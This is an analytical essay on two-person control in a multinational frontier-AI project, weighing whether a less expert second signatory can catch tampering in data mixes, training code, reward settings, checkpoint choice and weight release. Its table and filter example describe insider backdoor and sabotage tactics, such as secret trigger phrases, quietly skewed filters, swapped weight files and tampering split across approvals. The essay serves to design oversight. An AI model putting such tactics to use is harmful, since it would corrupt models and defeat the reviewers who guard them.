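# Two-person control in a joint AI project when the second signatory has far less expertise

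## Two signatures on a jointly trained model

A joint AI project is a plan for several states to develop one frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day) in a shared laboratory. An authorised engineer from one member state might secretly alter the model to suit that state, a risk that a national laboratory can mostly ignore. Any deliberate, concealed change by someone with authorised access counts as tampering. One old defence against tampering is two-person control, which requires two authorised people to take part in or approve an action before it can go ahead. In a joint project, the engineer who prepares a change (the proposer) would sign it first, and an engineer from another state (the second signatory) would have to sign it too.

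The two-person rule works best if the second signatory can tell a good change from a bad one. Some states have far more people with experience of building frontier models than others, and a second signatory without that experience may sign whatever the proposer submits. Sceptics can then argue that the weaker side's signature protects nothing. Whether they are right depends on what the signature is for, how much skill it takes to check a change, and how much help the weaker side can get.

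### Proposals and first steps

No group of states appears to have founded a laboratory of this kind by October 2026. The idea is usually called "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes it as many countries and companies pooling resources in a single civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, and adds that he is not sure it is the right overall plan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would otherwise depend on the United States or China. It cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

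Chatham House, a London policy institute, says some supporters of a CERN-like body would not have it build its own AI systems. It could instead arrange access to other developers' models so that researchers can test them. There would then be no joint model to countersign. Chatham House also points out that CERN's founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation, with legal immunities and direct contributions from governments, and that this protects it from political pressure. A second signatory would need some similar protection to refuse a powerful member's change.

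The European Union has come closest to a joint project. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) announced in February that the European Commission and its partners would choose one proposal to train a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One of those partners, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The details of the award come from secondary outlets. Foxxe Labs' *Europe's EUROPA Consortium Wins €300M Frontier AI Challenge with Multilingual Foundation Model* reports that on 19 June 2026 the Commission picked a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, with a dedicated cluster of 6,000 Nvidia chips. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* says the consortium will also get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year. European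 states therefore share some of the machines, but one consortium does the training, so the project is still some way from a laboratory in which governments check each other's engineers.

Project Tapestry is looser still. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit consortium that IBM and Meta founded, wants to use it to find out whether a network of institutions can develop frontier-scale AI without concentrating the work in one laboratory. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* lists participants from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and reports that about 30 of their researchers and representatives met in Paris to plan the project. The participants are institutions rather than states, and so far they have a planning report.

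### The training pipeline and its signing points

A second signature could go at one or more points in the training pipeline, the sequence of steps that produces a model, from collecting data to releasing the finished weights. Weights make up most of a model's parameters, and whoever has the file of weights has the model. Engineers first gather large amounts of text, code and images, clean it and decide how much of each kind to use. In pre-training, a program feeds this material to the model piece by piece and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. This stage uses most of the data and usually most of the computing time.

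After pre-training, a model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant. Engineers first train it on a much smaller set of selected examples, often questions with good answers. Then they let it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward, and the choice of what to reward shapes how the model behaves. Throughout post-training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The engineers test several and pick one to release.

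A joint project could not require two signatures on every change, since engineers on a large run make small adjustments all day. It would more plausibly require them only at the few points where changes matter most.

| Signing point | What the second signatory would see | What tampering there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data mix | A list of sources and the share of each | Slip in examples that teach the model to react to a secret phrase |
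| Training code | The altered lines of a program | Give some examples extra influence, or switch off a log |
| Reward settings | Scoring rules and their relative weight | Favour one state's interests on topics that testers rarely try |
| Choice of checkpoint | Test results for several saved copies | Prefer the copy in which a hidden habit has survived |
| Release of weights | A file and its digital fingerprint | Swap the file after the tests |

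At release, the second signatory can compare the fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that a program computes from its contents, with the fingerprint of the file about to be released. This takes care but no knowledge of machine learning. At the other four points, the signatory must judge what a change will do to a model that does not exist yet.

Someone could also tamper with the model through several changes, each with its own signatures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises states on guarding nuclear sites, warns in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* that a malicious act may consist of several acts separated by both time and space. A data source added in March might have no effect until someone changes a reward setting in June. A second signatory who reviews each change separately could find both reasonable.

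### What official rules ask of the second person

Two-person control is closely related to separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person controls every step. In the pipeline, the engineer who writes a data filter would not also run the tests on the finished model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both ideas in its catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* says that separation of duties helps to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". Dividing the work among a state's own engineers achieves little if the state orders them to tamper, because it has then arranged the collusion in advance. This is why the second signature should come from another state.

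Official texts disagree on how competent the second person must be. Control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue, "dual authorization", which NIST treats as another name for two-person control, requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands before the system executes them. NIST also advises rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and considering emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public. It does not mention skill, so any authorised engineer can be the second approver, regardless of how much he or she knows about the command.

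For changes to a system, the same catalogue has a stricter version, CM-5(4), which a joint project following NIST would have to consult because a data filter or a reward setting is part of a system. NIST expects two qualified individuals with the skills and expertise to determine whether proposed changes are "correct implementations of approved changes", and it expects both to be accountable. But this expectation appears in the explanatory discussion, and the control itself requires only dual authorisation. The expertise described is also limited to confirming that the work carries out a change somebody has already approved. Another control, CM-4, covers what the change might do to the system's security and has people with the necessary technical expertise analyse it beforehand. An optional addition to CM-4 has them do so in a separate test environment and look for, among other things, "intentional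 malice".

NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control* adds to the ambiguity by requiring each of the two people to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task at hand. NIST takes the entry from a US government glossary for national security systems, which took it from the Department of Defense. NIST thus publishes the same term both with and without a competence clause. A treaty that prescribed only "two-person control" would let members choose the reading that suited them.

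The rules for handling nuclear weapons are stricter. In *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the US Air Force set five conditions for joining a two-person team. Members had to be certified under a personnel reliability programme, know the task's safety requirements, have completed training, be assigned to the task, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The US Air Force (2020) later folded these rules into a broader instruction, DAFI 91-101, and weakened their stated aim. The original aim was to ensure that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect act, and the new one is to minimise and detect opportunities to do so. But the Air Force kept the detection clause word for word and marked it T-0, the tier of requirement that is hardest to waive.

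The US Air Force's current missile rules, *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), repeat the requirement for anyone working on a nuclear weapon. One member of a two-person launch crew may sleep on duty, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act at critical times, such as when the container holding the codes for authenticating orders is unlocked. Requiring two signatures only at a few named points in a training pipeline follows the same reasoning.

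Two further Air Force provisions bear directly on a joint project. A person who does not qualify for a two-person team may enter a restricted zone for a specific task only if a qualified team escorts them, and they never count as one of its two members. At allied bases with US weapons, foreign nationals may belong to a two-person team if their government runs an equivalent reliability programme. This is about the closest precedent for two-person control between states. The added condition concerns trustworthiness, and the foreign member must still meet the detection clause.

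The IAEA gives similar guidance for civilian nuclear sites, though the guidance does not bind states. It recommends that both people be "trained and technically qualified" and have a clear view of each other and of the nuclear material. It describes competence as the ability to recognise an unauthorised activity, assess it correctly, and report it early enough for others to intervene. The IAEA adds that the rule fails once the two become complacent, for example through long friendship, and that managers should rotate the pairs whenever possible. Rotating qualified people is difficult when one side has few experts. If State B has three engineers who can follow a change to the reward settings, the same three will sit beside the same colleagues from State A month after month.

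All these competence clauses depend on an agreed standard of correctness, which a frontier laboratory mostly lacks. Air Force crews work from approved technical orders and checklists, so an "incorrect act" is a departure from a document that both people have learned. CM-5(4) presupposes an approved change to compare with. On a frontier run, engineers often propose a change because no document specifies what to do, and the proposer's own note may be the best available description of the right result. A second signatory on a training pipeline would therefore find the nuclear clause harder to meet than the second airman does.

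The Air Force's rules support the sceptics, because under them an unqualified person does not count as the second person. But the rules reflect what an institution thinks is prudent, and they don't measure how much protection is lost when the second person lacks the skill. AC-3(2) shows that NIST saw some use in a second approval even from someone without that skill.

### The expertise gap

The expertise gap is the difference between the proposer's and the second signatory's ability to judge a given change. Between states, the most widely cited figures are about chips. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves roughly 5% for everyone else. Engineers learn frontier training largely by doing it, so experience is probably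 concentrated where the chips are. It may become more concentrated, since *Frontier AI Initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to carry out frontier training. Each such organisation will give a few hundred or a few thousand people that experience, and most states will not have one.

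Still, computing capacity is an indirect guide to where skilled people are. An engineer from a small European country may have spent five years at a laboratory in California and then gone home, and a joint project could hire her as that country's second signatory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative believes that the bridge powers together have the capabilities to build a frontier model. Even if they do, one member could supply nearly all of the talent, and two-person control requires both signatories to be skilled.

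The other common measure is the lag between models, which is the number of months before one state's best model matches a score that another state's model has already reached. Europe's position in 2026 shows that a lag exists. Cineca presented the Grand Challenge as a way to bridge a "strategic gap in high-end AI development", with the aspiration of producing a model that outperforms the world's best. However, a gap between models does not establish a gap between engineers.

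A state can lag because it is short of chips rather than expertise. If its engineers understand every step of the pipeline but have a tenth of the leader's machines, it will still trail, and its second signatories might be excellent. A state can also be close behind the leader without much expertise. It can copy published methods, start from weights that another developer has released, or train on the output of a stronger model. A team that catches up this way may be only months behind without having learned why a particular filter or reward setting works, which a checker needs to know.

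A lag also describes a state's best team, not the one person who reviews and signs a particular change. State B's leading specialists may prefer to build their own models and leave the joint laboratory to someone else. Even a strong engineer will know some parts of the pipeline far better than others, so the gap between the two signatories may be almost zero on training code and very wide on reward settings. No formula converts "nine months behind" into the chance that a particular engineer notices a particular fault. Somebody has to measure it by giving the engineer changes with known faults and counting how many he or she finds.

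### A change to a filter

Suppose a joint project has reached post-training. The laboratory has two million candidate examples, each a question with an answer, and uses a filter to select the ones the model will learn from. The filter is a short program that gets a score between 0 and 1 for each example from a scoring model and keeps the examples that score above a threshold.

An engineer from State A submits a change to this filter that raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 and replaces the scoring model with a newer version. She explains in a note that the old filter let through too many careless answers, and that small trial runs with the new filter did better on the usual tests. An engineer from State B must countersign. He is a capable programmer, but he has never worked on a frontier run.

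The second signatory can confirm that the program runs, that the threshold matches the note, and that the new scoring model is the one the note names. He can also read twenty of the discarded examples and agree that they are careless. Suppose, though, that the new scoring model also gives low marks to answers in which an assistant reports a security flaw it has found. The program then discards about 4,000 such examples, 0.2% of the total, and the finished model becomes slightly less likely to report such flaws. No line of the change mentions security, and everything in the note is true because the remaining answers are better on average. An honest engineer who hadn't noticed the side effect could have submitted exactly the same change.

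Under AC-3(2), his signature is valid as soon as State B puts him on the list. Under CM-5(4), he has a fair claim to be qualified if the approved change was "raise the threshold and update the scoring model", because he can confirm that the code does both. The US Air Force's standard would keep him off the team, and he would be obliged to tell his supervisor that he was not qualified for the task. His supervisor in State B may have nobody better to send. If so, the choice is between letting him sign and holding up a training run that several governments are paying for.

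## What a second signature does and when it is a rubber stamp

The sceptics' case against the engineer from State B has four premises:

1. A second signature protects the model only if the signatory would refuse some bad changes.
2. To refuse them, the signatory must be able to tell bad changes from good ones.
3. Telling them apart takes skill close to the proposer's.
4. The weaker state lacks this skill and can neither acquire nor borrow it in time.

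The argument's conclusion is that the weaker state's signature protects nothing. It follows if all four premises are true, so a defender of the second signature has to show that at least one is false. Even a small benefit would refute the conclusion, but the partners in a joint project also need to know whether the benefit is large enough to justify delaying every important change.

Premises 3 and 4 concern how hard checking is and how quickly people can learn it or get help. Premise 1 concerns what a signature is for. Under Premise 1, the second signatory is an examiner who passes or fails each change, but people who countersign in other fields do several other jobs, some of which require no opinion on the contents.

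### Six functions of a second signature

| Function | What it achieves | Machine-learning expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking lone action | No engineer can change the model without involving someone else | None |
| Witnessing | A second person confirms who made a change, when, and that the filed version is the one that ran | Very little |
| Catching mistakes | Honest errors come to light before they affect the model | Some for simple slips, a lot for side effects |
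| Catching tampering | Concealed changes come to light before they affect the model | A lot, because the proposer is hiding something |
| Giving a state's consent | A change goes ahead only with State B's agreement | None in the signatory, if someone else can advise the state |
| Leaving a record | Investigators can later find out what changed and who approved it | None to make the record, a lot to interpret it |

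On a missile crew, one officer can keep another from launching alone without judging the decision to launch. A launch requires two officers to turn separate keys, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. Neither officer has to know how the warhead works or whether the war is justified. Even a colleague who did not meet the US Air Force's detection clause would be an obstacle to an officer who had decided to launch alone.

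A joint project could build the same obstacle into its software through dual authorisation, with State B holding one of two digital keys. An engineer from State A could no longer alter a reward setting without telling anyone. She would have to submit the change, describe it and wait for State B's approval. This would stop a thief with one stolen password, and probably an angry employee acting on impulse. It would do much less against a patient state, which would submit the change with a plausible note.

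Premise 1 is partly true, because the second person must be willing to refuse something. A key-turner who turns his key whenever his colleague nods doesn't block anything. But he only has to refuse a launch without a valid order. Likewise, an engineer with no experience of frontier training can refuse a change that arrives without a note, or a file whose fingerprint doesn't match. Premise 2 is therefore too simple, because a careful clerk would notice what is wrong with some bad changes.

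In the United States, a notary public acts as a witness by checking the signer's identity and confirming that they are signing willingly. She doesn't assess whether the contract is sensible, but her stamp makes it harder to forge a signature or deny a genuine one. The second signatory could similarly confirm that the filter in the project's archive is the one that selected the training data. Without this check, State A could file a clean version and run a different one.

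A signatory will tend to be worse at catching tampering than his success at catching mistakes suggests, because the proposer behaves differently in the two cases. An engineer who has made an honest mistake wants someone to find it and will answer questions as well as she can. A saboteur who knows which engineer will countersign can choose the kind of change that engineer understands least.

Consent is a political function. An ambassador can sign a fisheries treaty without knowing any marine biology, because her government has taken advice and authorised her to sign. State B's engineer could sign on the same basis. But his consent protects State B's standing in the project more than it protects the model, and it could even work against State B. If tampering came to light a year later, State A could point out that State B's own engineer had approved the change.

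Expertise alone isn't enough either. Suppose the second signatory for the filter change is an excellent engineer who spots the lost security examples. His government depends on State A for chips, and his superior has told him not to hold up the run, so he signs. He has all the skill that premise 3 requires but protects the model no better than a novice would. He may do more harm than a novice, because anyone who later sees his name will assume an expert was satisfied.

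### Measuring a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approval given about as often to bad changes as to good ones. Two rates are enough to test for it. Let *a* be the chance that the signatory signs a sound change, and *b* the chance that he signs a tampered one. If *p* is the share of tampered changes among those submitted, Bayes' rule gives the share among those he signs:

tampered share after signing = *pb* ÷ (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

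Suppose that 1 change in 1,000 has been tampered with and that the signatory approves 98% of sound changes, so *a* = 0.98. If he also signs 95% of tampered changes, the risk that a signed change has been tampered with is about 0.97 in 1,000, which is about 3% lower than the original risk. If he signs only 30% of tampered changes, the risk falls to about 0.31 in 1,000. He approves nearly everything he sees in both cases, so an outsider could learn almost nothing from his overall approval rate about which kind of signatory he is.

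The second signatory can't improve matters just by refusing more often. If he tossed a coin, he would block half of the tampered changes and half of the sound ones, and 1 in 1,000 of the changes he signed would still be tampered. He would seem strict, but by this definition he would still be a rubber stamp. The ratio of *b* to *a* has to fall, which requires him to react differently to the two kinds of change.

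Even a good signatory will usually be wrong when he refuses. Out of 100,000 changes, 100 have been tampered with, and a signatory with *b* = 0.30 stops 70 of them. He also refuses 1,998 sound changes, which is more than 28 false alarms for each tampered change he stops. With *b* = 0.95, there are about 400. State A's engineers would have good statistical grounds for complaining about almost any refusal, and State B would have to defend its engineer knowing that he was probably mistaken.

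The rates also apply only if a refusal is final. If a saboteur can resubmit the same tampered change, and the signatory has an independent 30% chance of signing it each time, the change will be signed within three attempts about 66% of the time. A project would need to keep a list of refused changes and have someone else review any resubmissions.

The same person can be a rubber stamp at one signing point and a useful check at another. For a swapped file at release, *b* should be close to zero because the fingerprints won't match. For the filter change, the programmer from State B would probably sign the tampered version as readily as a sound one.

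### Formal and real authority

It may still be sensible for the second signatory to sign a change they can't judge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with a mathematical model of a boss (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A principal can always overrule her agent, but if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to accept his proposal. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

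In the model, the principal and the agent each try to find out what the available projects are worth. The principal's expected payoff is:

*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

The principal becomes informed with probability *E*, in which case she picks the project she likes best and gains *B*. If she remains uninformed, she depends on the agent, who is informed with probability *e*. If he is informed, he proposes his own favourite project, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree. The last term, *g*(*E*), is the burden on her of the effort she puts into becoming informed.

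Suppose State B is the principal and State A's proposer is the agent, with *B* = 100, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.8. If State B never checks anything, its expected payoff is 72. If it has a 10% chance of understanding each proposal, its expected payoff is 74.8, a gain of only 2.8 before subtracting the effort of checking. If the two states' interests are further apart, with *α* = 0.2, the same effort raises the payoff from 18 to 26.2, a gain about three times as large. State B therefore gains more from checking when it has reason to distrust the proposer. It gains least when the proposer is both able and trusted, so a signatory who has worked happily with State A for years has the least reason to make an effort.

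Aghion and Tirole conclude that an uninformed principal should always accept, but this depends on their basic model's assumption that the agent's favourite project is at worst useless to her. A tampered change can do real damage. Suppose a sound change is worth *V* to State B, a tampered one does damage *D*, and the chance of tampering is *p*. An uninformed signatory should accept only if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pD*. If 1 change in 1,000 is tampered with, he should sign only if *D* is less than 999 times *V*.

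This rule favours signing most changes to a filter or a training program, but refusing when one bad decision could be disastrous and waiting would do little harm. The clearest example is the release of the weights. The answer also depends on how much State B trusts State A. If State B thinks 1 change in 100 has been tampered with, its engineer should refuse once the possible damage from a tampered change exceeds 99 times the benefit of a sound one.

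The signatory can also make approval conditional on receiving certain information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her but doesn't know which. She can withhold approval until the agent gives her information that rules that project out. This works only with what they call hard information, which the recipient can verify at no cost. A fingerprint is hard information, and so is a count of the discarded examples by subject. The proposer's opinion that a new scoring model is "better calibrated" is soft information to somebody who can't test it. An unskilled signatory can insist on hard information, but somebody with more skill has to decide beforehand what information would rule out harm.

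The second signatory shouldn't expect the proposer to volunteer the information he needs to understand a change. In the same model, an agent under a principal's authority gains from briefing the principal only if *β*, the share of the agent's own benefit that the agent can expect when the principal gets her way, is greater than *e*, the agent's own chance of being informed. A proposer who is informed 90% of the time would help the signatory understand a change only if the signatory's preferred choice gave her more than 90% of what she wanted. The proposer therefore gains less from explaining a change as the expertise gap widens.

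It also matters when the second signatory gets involved. Aghion and Tirole mention that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they were not involved before receiving it. A second signatory who first hears of a change when the chips are already reserved is in much the same position.

### Deterring a saboteur

Premise 1 also leaves out deterrence. A saboteur who expects to be caught may not try, so the second signature can protect the model even if the signatory never refuses to sign.

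Suppose the first signatory gains *G* from tampering if nobody notices and loses *L* if she is caught, and the chance of being caught is *d*. Her expected gain is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, which is negative if *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss equals the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it only has to exceed 10%. Even a poor check can therefore deter tampering if the penalty is large compared with the gain.

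More checking can also do harm. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the more a principal interferes, the less willing the agent is to look for good projects. They contrast this with cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking unambiguously improves behaviour. Tampering is closer to embezzlement, because a treaty can forbid it in general terms. But an engineer who wants to tamper can usually find a change that would be legitimate if she had made it for another reason.

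An unskilled signatory is unlikely to reach the 10% threshold alone. With *b* = 0.95, he stops 5% of tampered changes. If experts later examine one signed change in five and recognise tampering in half of the tampered changes they read, the total chance of exposure rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5), or 14.5%, which is above the threshold.

That figure counts every fault found, including those that can't be proved to be sabotage. The engineer who wrote the filter could say that she hadn't noticed its side effect. If investigators can prove intent in only half of the cases, the chance of being caught falls to about 7%, which is too low. The experts would have to read two changes in five to raise it to 12%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the combination can plausibly reach 10% but can easily fall short.

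The experts do most of the detection in this example, but they still need the signatory because they depend on the record. If State A alone kept the archive, it could store a harmless version of each tampered change, and experts who read the archive later would not be able to detect the tampering. State B's engineer can confirm that the archive matches what ran, which requires only the skills of a careful witness.

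The size of the loss is a bigger problem. An individual saboteur may lose her career or go to prison. But if her government ordered the tampering, it will hardly prosecute her, so the loss has to fall on the state, perhaps through expulsion from the project. A member that supplies most of the chips may doubt that the others would expel it. If it expects to lose only twice what it would gain, the chance of detection has to exceed a third to deter it, and an unskilled signatory with occasional expert review is unlikely to provide that.

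Late discovery also makes deterrence harder. If the tampering is discovered after the model is in use, the saboteur may keep the gain as well as suffer the loss, so detection deters her only if *d* is greater than *G*/*L*. When the loss is nine times the gain, this raises the threshold only from 10% to about 11%, but when the loss is twice the gain, the threshold rises to 50%.

State B may also be unwilling to undo a harmful change it finds. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him later, but does so only when the damage is greater than the loss from reversing it. In a joint project, that loss could include repeating weeks of training, so a shrewd saboteur would keep the damage small enough for the other states to tolerate. Once anyone outside the project has a copy of the weights, the change may be impossible to reverse.

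### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and the manufacturer knows far more about the design than the FAA. In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control computer contained new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

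Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the first.

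After the second crash, the FAA asked an international team to review how it had approved the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and couldn't independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The FAA had received some information about the software, but in fragments that went to groups with little contact with each other.

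Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe this extension. Many of the documents were revisions of papers for an older 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The FAA received the safety analysis too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that left important assumptions in Boeing's internal papers.

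FAA flight-test staff knew about the extension, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told investigators they did not, according to a finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA representative who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals had not heard about the changes either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

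The approval of MCAS was therefore close to a rubber stamp. The certification engineers could hardly have treated a dangerous version differently from a harmless one, since their papers didn't describe the difference. The FAA's signature did have value in general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the agency's certification process with a major part in an exemplary safety record, including only one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. An institution can have a low *b* for familiar systems and a very high *b* for a new one that nobody has properly described to it.

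It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to a lack of expertise. The Boeing unit that handled certification on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that some of these engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. Yet it says that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a formal analysis of the new use of the stabiliser, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. If so, the FAA's engineers could have caught the fault without matching the expertise of Boeing's, which counts against premise 3. But the reviewers reached this view after two crashes, when they already knew where to look.

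More information might not have exposed every error, because Boeing and the FAA shared some assumptions. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in that time. The four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. A second signatory who learned the subject from the proposer's manuals may repeat the proposer's mistakes.

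The FAA had also handed much of the second signature to Boeing by letting certain Boeing employees approve documents on its behalf. It initially kept approval of the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on these employees, and procedures that made it difficult for them to talk directly to FAA engineers. The people signing for the regulator had the expertise, but they worked for the proposer. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the arrangement still didn't ensure their independence.

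The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the agency brought in an independent team of specialists to evaluate the redesigned software because it judged this necessary. Even then, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If that is right, a regulator that knew which system to examine still let the manufacturer affect the evidence.

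The inquiries disagree about where most of the blame lies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose report Democratic staff wrote, accuses the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and says the industry had captured its regulator. The Department of Transportation OIG puts more weight on weak guidance and poor communication, and notes that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Both accounts suggest that procedure alone would not protect a joint project, since all the required approvals were in place when the aircraft crashed.

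Some of the remedies would suit a second signatory with little expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that the FAA refuse any description of a function that is scattered among several documents, and that it make manufacturers point out every functional change early, however minor the hazard seems at first. State B's engineer could apply both rules immediately. He would have to apply them to every change, because a proposer who could decide which changes were important enough for two signatures could keep the dangerous ones from him. But neither rule would have stopped the filter change, which came with a single accurate note.

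## How much skill it takes to check another engineer's work

Many tasks take much less skill to check than to do, which casts doubt on premise 3 of the sceptics' argument, that a second signatory needs skill close to the proposer's to tell a bad change from a good one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm within a minute that 89 × 97 is the answer. If reviewing a training pipeline were like this, a capable programmer from State B could check work he could not have produced.

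In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a case closer to engineering. People who have no idea how to repair an air conditioner can see that it works again after someone else repairs it. Similarly, if an engineer claims in the note on a new data filter that small trial runs did better on the usual tests, the second signatory can repeat the trials and compare the scores. He would discover a false claim even if he had no idea why the filter should work. This weakens premise 2 as well, because the signatory only has to run the test honestly to tell the bad change from the good one.

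But the owner of the air conditioner has confirmed only what the technician promised, not that she left the wiring safe, which he might not think to ask about. A second signatory has the same problem with side effects. To confirm that nothing else got worse, he has to know what else could have changed, and engineers learn that mostly by training models. A dishonest proposer makes this harder because she can exploit any single effect that nobody thinks to examine. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about the claims in a proposer's note, but more plausible about the effects the note leaves out.

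### Judging the engineer instead of the change

A signatory who can't judge a change might try to judge the engineer who proposes it. Goldman's paper is about a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice doesn't trust his own opinions on the subject enough to use them, and time, cost or ability stops him from becoming an expert before he has to decide. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, calls it "extremely unpromising" for him to settle the question himself, because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage.

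Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. A second signatory usually hears from only one expert, so this evidence loses much of its value.

Arguments are the hardest kind of evidence for a less expert signatory to check. An expert's case rests largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only people in the field can judge. A novice watching two experts debate can't assess their objections, but if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, he can infer that the first probably knows more. With a single proposer, there is no debate to watch. The signatory can raise objections himself, but only those he can think of, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from good coaching.

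The agreement of other experts is worth something only if they would have noticed a mistake. Let *H* be the claim that a change is sound, and suppose that expert X has already endorsed it. By Goldman's reasoning, the endorsement of another expert, Y, is further evidence only if

P(Y endorses | X endorses, *H* true) > P(Y endorses | X endorses, *H* false)

Let *a* be the chance that the second signatory signs a sound change, and *b* the chance that he signs a tampered one. If *a* and *b* are equal, he is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of the proposer, which is almost exactly a rubber stamp.

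The same test applies to State A's other engineers. If five of them endorse the filter because they trust the proposer's trial runs, and would have endorsed a tampered version for the same reason, State B has learned nothing from them. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about experts who depend on each other is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. This objection matters to a novice who has to guess how independent the experts are, but a project could avoid guessing by measuring *a* and *b* with planted faults.

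Goldman describes two ways in which Y's opinion can be independent enough to count. Y may reach it without using X's reasoning at all, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. The programmer from State B could run the experiment if he had some computing time, but his inexperience would make it harder for him to think of new objections.

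Credentials are easy to check but don't help much here, since an engineer who is good enough to build an excellent filter is also good enough to hide a fault in one. The proposer's interests are more useful. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The signatory knows which government employs the proposer, but her employer is the same for every change she submits, so knowing it gives him a general reason to be careful without showing which changes need the most care. It is most useful to him when a change affects a subject in which State A has a stake, such as how the model answers questions about State A's borders.

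Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge now can become easy for anyone to judge later. Only astronomers can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If the proposer predicts that a change will raise a test score by two points, the signatory can wait and check the score. But a saboteur would keep a perfect record until the day she tampered, and the effect of a change never becomes obvious if nobody tests for it.

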